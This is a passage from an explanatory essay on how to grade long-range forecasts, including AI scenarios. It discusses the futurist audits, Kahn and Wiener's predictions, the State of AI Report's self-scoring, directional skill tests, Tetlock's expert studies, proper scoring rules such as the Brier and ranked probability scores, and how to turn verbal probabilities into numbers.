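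Luu accused Karnofsky of "rounding up" in the same way as the futurists. He objected to dropping the near misses, and to Karnofsky's description of Kurzweil as between "mediocre" and "fine", which relied on the volunteer audits' disputed totals. He also thought Arb had given full marks to statements that weren't predictions. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make sport too predictable to be interesting. Another was that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent, which only continued a trend.

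The near misses explain little of the gap between the two audits. Counting Arb's ambiguous predictions as misses lowers the three writers' scores by 3 to 9 percentage points, and even Heinlein scores 28%, compared with 10% for Luu's best futurist. The rest of the gap must come from which people the auditors chose, which statements they counted as predictions and how literally they read them. Luu did not regrade Arb's whole list, so nobody can tell from his examples how far the scores would fall under his rules.

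Luu accepts that the three writers did much better than his futurists, even with near misses counted as wrong. This supports Karnofsky's more modest claim that long-range prediction isn't hopeless, but it doesn't show that the writers had skill, because Arb had no baseline. The choice of writers may also have raised their hit rate. Karnofsky chose them because science-fiction readers call them the "Big Three", and authors whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may have been less likely to earn that name.

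Luu gives strong evidence that readers shouldn't take confident futurists literally or trust the scores they give themselves. His evidence is weaker on whether Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon understood where things were heading, because he didn't score any of them separately on direction. He was also the only grader, and he didn't finish Kaku's book.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what the old records imply for forecasts of AI. Karnofsky expects modern forecasts to be better than those of the science-fiction writers because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, weighed counterarguments and stated probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is only as good as the knowledge behind it. He points to a model Karnofsky relied on, which estimates the chance of AI transforming the world this century. The estimate ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes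 after 2025, and Luu considers that assumption a guess. The audits can't settle this disagreement because neither graded forecasts made the way Karnofsky describes.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list in 2002. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

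Albright's experts used a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", for a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not yet"
4. "Oops", for a prediction that was just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. This mixes difficulty with accuracy. If seven experts grade an unremarkable forecast "okay" and one grades it "not yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight agree that it came true. It would pass if one of the seven had graded it "bingo" instead. Separate grades for accuracy and difficulty would have avoided this.

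Kahn and Wiener also gave a rare indication of their confidence. They wrote that someone responsible could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser suggests that they may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, which would make them extremely overconfident, or they may have meant that 90 to 95 of them each had a high chance, perhaps 65% to 90%. On the second interpretation, even if only 90 innovations had a 65% chance and the other ten had none, they should have expected about 58 successes, compared with the roughly 45 that occurred.

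Muehlhauser prefers the first interpretation because of a second list in the book, with 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which implies chances of roughly 17% to 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the 100 innovations must have had a chance above 83%. But the chances on the two lists may have overlapped, so this supports the first interpretation without proving it.

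Karnofsky draws a different lesson from the same result. He notes that people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence. In his view, this shows that they were overconfident, but not that they had nothing useful to say. The distinction helps in grading scenarios, because an author who is right 45% of the time about surprising developments could be well worth reading if readers treat each prediction as closer to a coin toss than a certainty.

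However, it is hard to know how surprising the developments were. In his 2019 review, Muehlhauser looked for audits of large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found none that avoided all the main problems, such as vague wording and the lack of a baseline. According to Karnofsky, the forecasts in two of the audits Muehlhauser identified were 76% and 37% accurate overall, but Karnofsky found these figures hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

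Muehlhauser also found that forecasters usually had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters risked very little by being confident.

### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report checks its own forecasts every year. It defines a partial hit as a prediction that was "directionally right" but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible.

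Counting the 13 partial hits among the 69 graded forecasts as full hits would raise the hit rate from 48% to 67%, while half credit would raise it to 57%. The grading rule matters much more in some years. The ten forecasts in the 2024 edition had 5 hits, 2 partial hits and 3 misses, and those in the 2025 edition had 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. With no credit for partial hits, the hit rate fell from 50% to 20%, even though the number of misses stayed the same. With half credit, it fell only from 60% to 45%.

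The State of AI Report gives no credit for predictions that come true late. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss a year later, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022. Kurzweil called predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true a year or two late. Directional credit can therefore mean quite different things to different authors.

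The authors also compared their accuracy by topic, using 57 forecasts from the 2018 to 2024 editions. With half credit, they scored 75% on industry, which covers adoption, products and company behaviour, but only 38% on investment, where they had predicted chip company mergers that never closed and waves of acquisitions that never got past rumours. They conclude that they are better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do within a year.

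This may be right, but the sample is tiny. The ten industry forecasts included 7 hits, 1 partial hit and 2 misses, and the four investment forecasts included 1 hit, 1 partial hit and 2 misses. If each investment forecast had the same 53% chance of a full hit as those editions' forecasts overall, the chance of at most one full hit in four would be about 27%. One more hit in place of a miss would have raised the investment score from 38% to 63%.

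The report argues that a coin toss is the wrong benchmark for its record because most of the events it predicts are unlikely. That is fair, but it doesn't say how unlikely each one was. Under strict grading, someone who bet against every forecast at even odds would have been right 36 times out of 69 and made a small profit. If the events were rare, though, nobody would have offered even odds, and betting against the forecasts would have been expensive.

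### When directional credit is fair

Strict grading can penalize precise forecasts. Suppose one author predicts that productivity growth will rise and another that it will rise from 2% to 4% by 2030. If it rises to 3%, the first author gets a hit and the second a miss, although the second took more risk and was just as right about the direction. Directional credit gives both the same score.

Before the outcome is known, the grader should announce a rule for partial credit that specifies which errors can still earn credit, how much they earn and how far the quantity has to move. For productivity growth, the grader might require a rise of at least half a percentage point by the original deadline. Without such a rule, a sympathetic grader could count 2.1% as movement in the right direction, or wait until 2033 for a better figure.

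The grader must also apply the directional test to literal hits, because rechecking only the misses can only raise the score. Caplan bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and won because Britain left at the end of that month. A grader who would have given his opponent credit for being a month off should take some away from Caplan. Luu counted Dixon's prediction that digital cameras would match film by 2020 as a hit, but they did so much earlier that Dixon had badly underestimated the pace of change.

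The baseline has to go through the same test, since "the trend continues" will often get the direction right as well.

Finally, the grader should publish the strict score next to the directional one, along with the number of hits, partial hits and misses. Yegge's scores are 50% strict and 78–89% directional. Readers who need to know whether something will happen by a certain date can use the strict score, but the directional score is enough for those who only want to know which way the software industry was heading.

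## Testing directional calls against chance

Someone who keeps predicting "up" in a growing economy will build a good record without any insight. Meteorologists and economists have developed several ways to check whether a forecaster's calls are more informative than always making the same prediction.

### Twenty calls on employment

Suppose an author predicts whether employment will rise or fall over the next year in each of 20 occupations, and gives no probabilities. A contingency table counts how often each call met each outcome:

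| | Employment rose | Employment fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author said "up" | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Author said "down" | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The author's directional calls were right for 15 of 20 occupations, or 75%. But employment rose in 15 of the 20, so predicting a rise in every occupation would have scored the same.

Another baseline is a forecaster who says "up" as often as the author but picks the occupations at random. This forecaster says "up" 80% of the time, and 75% of the outcomes are rises, so on average 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of all calls are correct "up" calls. Another 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% are correct "down" calls. The hit rate expected by chance is therefore 65%.

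The Heidke skill score measures how far the author got from chance towards perfection. If *p* is the author's hit rate and *p\** is the hit rate expected by chance, then

Heidke score = (*p* − *p\**) / (1 − *p\**) = (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.29.

A perfect record scores 1 and random calls score 0 on average. Always answering "up" also scores exactly 0, because its actual hit rate and the hit rate expected by chance are both 75%. The calculation is the same as unweighted kappa for two graders, with the outcomes in place of the second grader.

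According to *Forecast verification*, random chance is usually not the best baseline, at least in meteorology. DTC's *Binary Categorical Skill Scores* describes software for weather forecasters that lets users substitute another baseline, such as a forecast of no change. If the grader replaces *p\** with the 75% from "always up", the author's score drops from 0.29 to 0.

Both results are correct. Half of the author's four "down" calls came true, although only a quarter of the occupations shrank, so these calls contained some information. But calling all four "up" would also have produced two hits and two misses. The author's list would help someone looking for occupations at risk, but not someone who only wants to be right as often as possible.

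The Peirce skill score asks how well the author told rises from falls. It takes the share of rises that the author called "up" and subtracts the share of falls that the author also called "up":

Peirce score = 13/15 − 3/5 = 0.87 − 0.60 = 0.27.

Someone who always says "up" gets a Peirce score of 1 − 1 = 0. The Peirce score gives more weight to the less common outcome. Calling one more fall correctly would have raised it from 0.27 to 0.47, but one more rise would have raised it only to 0.33. The Heidke score would have risen from 0.29 to 0.47 with the extra fall, or to 0.38 with the extra rise. The Peirce weighting suits a reader who cares most about spotting the occupations that shrink, but it makes the score unstable when falls are very rare. If only one occupation had shrunk, the call on that occupation would have moved the Peirce score by a full point.

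Neither score shows whether the author was just lucky. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, derived a test for this. The documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library for the programming language Python, gives the test statistic as

*S* = (*p* − *p\**) / √(*v* − *w*),

where

*v* = *p\**(1 − *p\**) / *n*

*w* = [(2*y* − 1)² *z*(1 − *z*) + (2*z* − 1)² *y*(1 − *y*)] / *n*.

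Here *n* is the number of calls (20), *y* is the share of outcomes that were rises (0.75) and *z* is the share of calls that were "up" (0.8). The variance of the hit rate would be *v* if the grader knew the chance rate in advance. Subtracting *w* corrects for estimating the chance rate from the same 20 calls.

In the example, *v* is 0.0114 and *w* is 0.0054, so *S* is 0.10 / 0.077, or about 1.3. A Python version by the programmer vpekar includes one more small term, which barely changes the result. With many calls and no skill, *S* follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. A value of 1.3 is not significant at the 5% level, because a forecaster with no skill would score at least that high about 10% of the time.

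Even this is probably too generous, because the normal distribution is a rough approximation with so few calls. Fisher's exact test avoids the problem by counting arrangements. If the author had assigned four "down" calls at random among the 20 occupations, at least two would have landed on the five shrinking ones in 25% of the possible arrangements, so a record like this one is quite easy to get by luck.

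### How professional forecasters did on direction

In *Directional Forecasts of GDP and Inflation*, Sinclair, Stekler and Kitzinger (2007) applied these tests to forecasts by Federal Reserve staff from 1966 to 1997. They compared the forecasts with figures published 45 to 60 days after each quarter, so later redefinitions of the statistics did not affect the results.

In the last month of a quarter, the staff's calls on whether the economy was growing in that quarter turned out as follows:

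| | Economy grew | Economy did not grow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forecast growth | 113 | 6 | 119 |
| Staff forecast no growth | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 118 | 21 | 139 |

The hit rate was 92%, compared with 85% for always predicting growth. The Heidke score is 0.69 and the Peirce score is 0.67, and the probability of getting such a result by luck is below 0.1%. This shows skill, though the quarter was almost over and the staff could already see some of its data.

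The evidence of skill was weaker for the longer forecasts. For growth calls four months ahead, the Pesaran–Timmermann test gave a p-value of 0.06. For calls on whether inflation would rise or fall, the p-value was 0.10 four months ahead and 0.08 five months ahead. A central bank's staff therefore could not clearly beat chance on the direction of inflation four or five months ahead, whereas AI scenarios often make directional claims about the next five or ten years.

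Sinclair and colleagues also tested growth and inflation together, because forecasters usually present them as one picture of the economy. There are four possible combinations, such as growth with rising inflation. In the last month of the quarter, the staff got both directions right in 100 of 139 cases (72%), compared with 37% expected by chance. A grader could likewise test both parts together for a scenario that combines growth with falling employment, where each part might be easy to get right alone.

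There are two reasons to read these results cautiously. The 32 years contain only 128 quarters, so at least 11 of the 139 calls cover a quarter that another call already covers. The tests also give every call equal weight, although forecasting is probably harder just before a recession, when it matters most.

Forecasters can score much worse when they must get the size of a change right as well as its direction. Sitthiyot and Holasut (2024), in *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, graded three Thai organisations on whether growth and inflation would be higher or lower than the year before. The Bank of Thailand got the direction of growth right in 18 of 21 years. When its forecast also had to be within half a percentage point of the outcome, it was right in only 7. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.16 on their skill index, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for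 random calls.

Sitthiyot and Holasut conclude that with this narrow band the three organisations were at best little better than guessing. I think this is too harsh, because Thai growth ranged from −6.1% to 7.8% and a random guess would rarely have come within half a point. Getting 7 hits out of 21 may still show considerable skill. The 18 correct directions, however, may be weaker evidence of skill than they appear. Growth tends to recover after a very bad year, so predicting a return to the average might also have done well, but Sitthiyot and Holasut did not test that baseline.

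A forecast with smaller numerical errors isn't necessarily better at predicting direction. In a teaching example by the economist Steve Cook, the forecast with larger errors better predicts which way the series will move.

### Adding "about the same"

If "about the same" is allowed as a third answer, the grader must choose how small a change counts as no change. Suppose the grader of the 20 employment calls decides afterwards that any change under 1% is "about the same". If 8 of the 15 rises and 3 of the 5 falls were smaller than that, the outcomes become 7 rises, 11 cases of little change and 2 falls. The accuracy of "always up" drops from 75% to 35%, and "always about the same" becomes the best simple baseline at 55%. The author, who only said "up" or "down", can now be right at most 9 times out of 20.

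A grader who knows the outcomes could make the author look good or bad by moving the thresholds that separate "up", "down" and "about the same". Setting the thresholds from past data, so that each answer was correct a third of the time, can prevent this. Seasonal weather forecasters do this with rainfall, according to training slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. If changes in a quantity follow a normal distribution, the middle third lies within 0.43 standard deviations of the average change. When that average is a rise, "about the same" means about the usual rise rather than no change, so the grader should say which meaning applies.

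The Heidke score and the Pesaran–Timmermann test both work with three outcomes. Pesaran and Timmermann applied a three-way version of their test to a survey of demand among French manufacturers. But the Heidke score counts all errors equally, so calling "up" before a fall is penalized no more than calling "up" before a year of little change.

The Gerrity score takes the size of the error into account. Each call earns or loses points, and the score is the average over all calls. Let *d* be the share of outcomes that were falls and *u* the share that were rises, and define two odds:

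*A* = (1 − *d*) / *d*, the odds against a fall

*B* = *u* / (1 − *u*), the odds of a rise.

The points are then:

| Call and outcome | Formula | Equal thirds | 2 falls, 11 little change, 7 rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Down", correct | (*A* + *B*) / 2 | 1.25 | 4.77 |
| "About the same", correct | (1/*A* + *B*) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| "Up", correct | (1/*A* + 1/*B*) / 2 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| "Down" confused with "about the same" | (*B* − 1) / 2 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
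| "Up" confused with "about the same" | (1/*A* − 1) / 2 | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| "Up" confused with "down" | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When the three outcomes are equally common, the penalty for missing by two steps is four times the penalty for missing by one. Giving the same answer every time scores 0 on average, whichever answer it is, so a forecaster gains nothing by always choosing "about the same".

The Gerrity score also gives more points for correctly calling unlikely outcomes. This is useful for AI scenarios, which are usually forecasts of something unusual. But in the last column, one correct "down" call is worth 4.77 points, which adds 0.24 to the average over 20 calls. A single lucky guess could make a poor forecaster look skilled, so the grader should not rely on this score when one of the outcomes has occurred only once or twice.

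### Tetlock's three-way questions

Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes a tournament in which he gave 284 experts questions that mostly had three answers. He asked whether a country's growth would accelerate, slow or stay about the same over the next two or five years, and asked similar questions about inflation, unemployment, taxes and government spending. The blogger Jason Collins gives an example in which the middle answer was growth between 1.75% and 3.25%.

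According to Muehlhauser, each expert assessed four countries, two of them outside their speciality, on an average of 17 such variables. The experts gave each of the three answers a probability, so Tetlock could also measure calibration.

Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The easiest was a "dart-throwing chimp" that gives each answer a probability of one third. Others were Berkeley undergraduates, simple rules that predicted more of the same, and statistical models. The experts beat the undergraduates but barely beat the chimp. Dan Gardner and Tetlock write on Cato Unbound that the average expert did slightly worse than the rules that extrapolated recent trends. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the statistical models did far better than the experts.

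Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately picked difficult and controversial questions and left out those that experts would find too obvious. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he calls the questions "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock did make the task easy for the chimps, which stand for random guessing, by reducing each question to three sensible answers. Caplan's objection is a good reason not to conclude that experts know little in general, but it is a much weaker excuse for their losing to simple extrapolation, which was tested on the same questions.

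People often cite the book as evidence that expert forecasts become worthless after about five years. Tetlock himself later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". But the scores that Muehlhauser reproduces from the book show only a small decline between short-term forecasts (one or two years) and long-term ones (mostly three to five years). They convert roughly as follows:

| | Typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
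|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-specialists, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-specialists, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

The experts' small advantage in telling outcomes apart disappeared in the longer forecasts. But nobody was very accurate even in the short term, so accuracy could not fall much.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book had almost no data beyond five years and so could not show that long-range forecasting is futile. They examined forecasts for up to 25 years ahead that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where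 specialists had no initial advantage.

That study had few participants and did not cover economics. For economic indicators, Tetlock and colleagues repeat that the experts had trouble beating extrapolation from base rates. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that those who beat chance on five-year questions still don't beat simple extrapolation. Someone whose five-year AI scenario clearly beat simple extrapolation on a fair number of economic claims would therefore have done something that most of Tetlock's experts could not.

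### How many calls it takes

Detecting skill with this test takes more directional calls than most scenarios contain. If the forecaster who made the 20 employment calls kept exactly the same proportions, the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic would pass 1.645 after 33 calls. But proportions vary by chance, so a forecaster with this much skill would need about 75 calls to have an 80% chance of passing. A forecaster with half as much skill would need about 300, because halving the skill quadruples the number of calls needed.

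A grader can make a similar estimate for any baseline that has a known hit rate. If the baseline is right with probability *p*₀ and the author with probability *p*₁, the number of calls needed is about

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

This assumes a 5% risk of mistaking luck for skill and an 80% chance of detecting real skill.

| Baseline's hit rate | Author's true hit rate | Independent calls needed |
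|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | about 40 |
| 50% | 60% | about 150 |
| 50% | 55% | about 620 |
| 33% | 40% | about 320 |

All of these figures assume that the calls are independent, but economic claims in the same narrative rarely are. Suppose a scenario predicts that output will rise, hours worked will fall and productivity will rise. Productivity is output divided by hours, so if the first two predictions come true, the third must too. Profits, tax revenue and share prices also often rise with output.

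An author who makes ten independent claims by tossing coins has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. If five of the claims follow one trend and five follow another, the author only has to guess two trends, and the chance of getting all ten right is 25%.

Under the formula for correlated claims given earlier, ten claims with an average correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more claims hardly helps, because the effective number of independent claims can never exceed 1 divided by the average correlation, or 2 in this case. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 20 employment calls to about 7 independent ones and the test statistic from 1.3 to about 0.8.

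Grading more authors doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that professional forecasters' errors are significantly correlated in a long-running American survey that covers growth, unemployment, industrial production and inflation. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) cites a review that found the Bank of England's errors barely distinguishable from those of outside forecasters. Forecasters tend to make similar mistakes even when they use different theories and methods. If ten writers predicted in 2026 that AI would reduce office employment, and it then fell, we would learn little about which of them had understood why.

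Dependence between forecast errors can also hide skill. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) finds that a standard test for comparing two forecasts can miss a real advantage over a naive baseline when errors persist from one period to the next. Finding no significant skill in a short run of yearly calls therefore doesn't show that the person who made them has none.

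The best remedy is to collect calls on different countries, industries and periods, but combining them can overstate the author's skill. Suppose an author calls "up" for nurses and "down" for typists every year for ten years, and both trends continue. The combined table has 20 correct calls and a Heidke score of 1, although assuming that each trend would continue would have produced the same calls. The outcome never changed within either occupation, so the author had no chance to show skill.

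## Scoring probabilities over ordered outcomes

A forecaster who gives probabilities tells a grader more than one who only says "up" or "down". Suppose two people forecast whether AI progress by 2030 will be slow, moderate or rapid, the three scenarios in the Chicago Fed survey:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Forecast B | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Progress then turns out to be rapid. Both forecasters gave that outcome 40%, but A put most of the remaining probability on the neighbouring scenario and B put most of it on the scenario at the opposite end. Whether A scores better than B depends on the scoring rule.

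### Three scoring rules

Lower is better in all three rules as defined here. Let *pᵢ* be the probability given to outcome *i*, and let *oᵢ* be 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The Brier score adds up the squared errors:

Brier score = Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)².

*Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. Forecast A scores 0.1² + 0.5² + (0.4 − 1)² = 0.62. Forecast B has the same three errors in a different order, so it also scores 0.62.

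The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the outcome that happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(*p* of that outcome).

A and B tie again, at −ln 0.4 = 0.92. This rule penalizes false certainty severely, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* points out that going from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong.

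The ranked probability score takes the order of the outcomes into account. Let *Pₖ* be the total probability given to outcome *k* and everything below it, and let *Oₖ* be 1 if the actual outcome was *k* or lower and 0 if it was higher. Then

Ranked probability score = Σ (*Pₖ* − *Oₖ*)²,

added up over every outcome except the highest. Forecast A gave 0.1 to "slow" and 0.6 to "slow or moderate". Neither happened, so its score is 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37. B scores 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61.

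The rule in effect scores forecasts on two yes-or-no questions: whether progress will be faster than slow, and whether it will be rapid. Both forecasters gave 40% on the second question. A wins because A gave 90% on the first, while B gave only 50%.

The formulas for these scores vary between studies. Some authors divide the ranked probability score by the number of outcomes minus one, which would make it 0.185 for A and 0.305 for B. For yes-or-no events, many studies count only the error on "yes", which halves the Brier score. A grader should check the formulas before comparing scores from two studies.

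### Why a proper score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The squared error will be (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects

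*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, and the other term is smallest when *p* = *q*. The Brier score adds up errors of this kind over every outcome, and the ranked probability score adds them up over every yes-or-no question, so both are strictly proper. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is lowest at *p* = *q*.

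Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus describes a naive rule that gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they put on whatever happened, where higher is better. Someone who honestly gives a fair die a 1/6 chance of landing on six will average 0.72 points. The same person would average 0.80 by claiming the chance is 5%.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their true probabilities only if they care about their average score. An author who wants to be remembered as the one person who predicted rapid progress may still exaggerate its probability, because one striking correct forecast can bring more attention than a good average.

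### Skill against a stated baseline

To turn a score into a measure of skill, the grader compares it with a baseline's score:

Skill = 1 − forecaster's score / baseline's score.

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast as good as the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative number. Brier's example has ten rain forecasts with a score of 0.19. It rained three of the ten times, so the best constant forecast would have been 30%, which scores 0.42. The forecaster's skill was therefore 0.55. But nobody could have known the 30% in advance, so Brier recommended using past climate records. If those had suggested 20%, the baseline would have scored 0.44 and the skill would have been 0.57.

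The baseline made little difference there, but it matters a lot for forecasts A and B. Here are their skill scores based on the ranked probability score, when progress is rapid:

| Baseline | Slow, moderate, rapid | Baseline's score | A's skill | B's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Economists' average in the Chicago Fed survey | 38.6%, 47.4%, 14.0% | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

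B did better than the average economist but worse than someone who gave each scenario the same chance, so how good B looks depends on the baseline. The same problem arises in epidemiology. *Mind the Baseline* tried ten kinds of baseline on forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza and found that the choice strongly affected the results. A grader should name the baseline when collecting the forecasts, since it is easy to find one afterwards that makes a forecast look good.

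With several scenario sets, the grader should add up all the scores before dividing by the baseline's total, because dividing separately for each set would reward dishonest forecasts. The economists' average would score 0.89 if progress were rapid but only 0.17 if it were moderate, so dividing by it would make the same error count about five times as much in the moderate case. Forecasters could then improve their expected skill by reporting a higher probability for the moderate scenario than they believed.

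### Whether a near miss should count

*Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014) traces the ranked probability score to a 1969 note by the meteorologist Edward Epstein. In 1970, Murphy recommended that forecasters use it at least alongside the Brier score when outcomes have an order. In *Sensitivity to distance and baseline distributions in forecast evaluation* (2009), Jose, Nau and Winkler developed families of strictly proper scoring rules that give more credit for probability placed near the actual outcome and measure each forecast against a chosen baseline.

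The liveliest debate over whether scores should account for the order of outcomes has been about football. Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, argue that the type of outcome should determine the score. If the winning lottery number is 10, guesses of 9 and 49 are equally wrong, but if tomorrow's temperature is 10 degrees, a forecast of 9 is much better than one of 49. They think football results are more like temperatures, because a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. All nine earlier studies of football forecasts that they reviewed used scores that ignored this order.

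Constantinou and Fenton invented five matches, each with two competing forecasts, and decided which forecast deserved the better score. Only the ranked probability score favored their choice in all five. In the most disputed match, the home team won. One forecast had given 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and the other had given 60%, 20% and 20%. They preferred the first, although it gave a home win less probability, because it would have been more useful to a gambler betting that the home team wouldn't lose.

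Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that a single result can't show which forecast was better. If a home win had been certain, the second forecast would have been closer to the truth, but the ranked probability score would reward the first for putting probability on a draw that couldn't happen. For the gambler, Wheatcroft suggests scoring the yes-or-no forecast the gambler needs.

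The logarithmic, Brier and ranked probability scores are all proper, so Wheatcroft compared how reliably each one identifies the better forecaster from a limited number of matches. He converted bookmakers' odds for 39,343 English matches into probabilities, treated some of these as the true probabilities and drew results from them at random. One forecaster always knew the true probabilities, and the other used those of a similar match. When the two forecasters differed only slightly, the logarithmic score identified the perfect one most often, followed by the Brier score and then the ranked probability score. When they differed more, the Brier and ranked probability scores performed about equally well, and the logarithmic score still tended to do better than both.

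This is good evidence that rewarding nearness doesn't help a grader find a perfect forecaster. But nobody forecasts AI progress perfectly, and Wheatcroft left open which kinds of imperfect forecast each rule prefers. A government that trusted forecast A would have prepared for considerable change, while one that trusted B might have done very little. The ranked probability score captures that difference by scoring yes-or-no questions separately, much as Wheatcroft advises. The logarithmic score, however, makes better use of small samples, and AI scenarios offer very few outcomes. A grader could reasonably commit to publishing both scores.

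Another weakness of the ranked probability score is that it depends on the distances between outcomes as well as their order. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) shows that the score corresponds to a distance equal to the number of steps between two outcomes. But nobody has established that moderate AI progress is as far from slow as it is from rapid. A grader who considers the step from moderate to rapid three times as large as the step from slow to moderate can multiply the term for the larger step by three, which gives A a score of 1.09 and B a score of 1.33. The score remains proper as long as the grader fixes the weights in advance.

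Some alternatives are not proper scoring rules, though the papers describing them don't mention this. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) objects that the ranked probability score favours symmetric forecasts and that its penalty may grow too slowly with distance. It describes a replacement that sums the absolute cumulative errors and squares the total. Someone who thought the three scenarios equally likely would expect a score of 0.41 if they reported that honestly, but 0.33 if they claimed to be certain of moderate progress. Lower scores are better, so this rule rewards forecasters for overstating their confidence in the middle scenario.

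### Turning "likely" into a number

Most scenarios use words such as "likely" instead of probabilities, so a grader has to convert the words into numbers before applying these rules. One option is a fixed conversion table, like the IPCC's. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built a table from how people understand the words and found that it worked better than the IPCC's. But a table is fair only to authors who used it when writing their scenarios.

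Another option is to have forecasters record numerical probabilities when they write their forecasts. Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa did this for internal use, on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10, but their finished reports gave the probabilities only in words. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) collected the internal versions from March 2005 to December 2011 and found 3,881 judgements. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those forecasts had numbers. Two outside experts judged the outcomes. Each graded a different set of forecasts, except for 50 that both graded, and they agreed on 90% of those.

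After removing forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts. Their average Brier score, on the 0-to-1 version, was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' skill score was 0.69. The analysts were also too cautious, in that events they called 90% likely happened more than 90% of the time. Moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% cut the typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to under 5.

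These results are far better than those of Tetlock's experts, though the analysts mostly looked less than a year ahead and chose what to forecast. But in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes later examined 3,622 forecasts and found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. The 2,013 forecasts in that study whose verbal probabilities could be translated into numbers were again well calibrated but underconfident.

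When the authors left no numbers, readers can supply them. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, developed a method for this at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the American government. They applied it to 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two declassified American intelligence estimates. The method has four steps:

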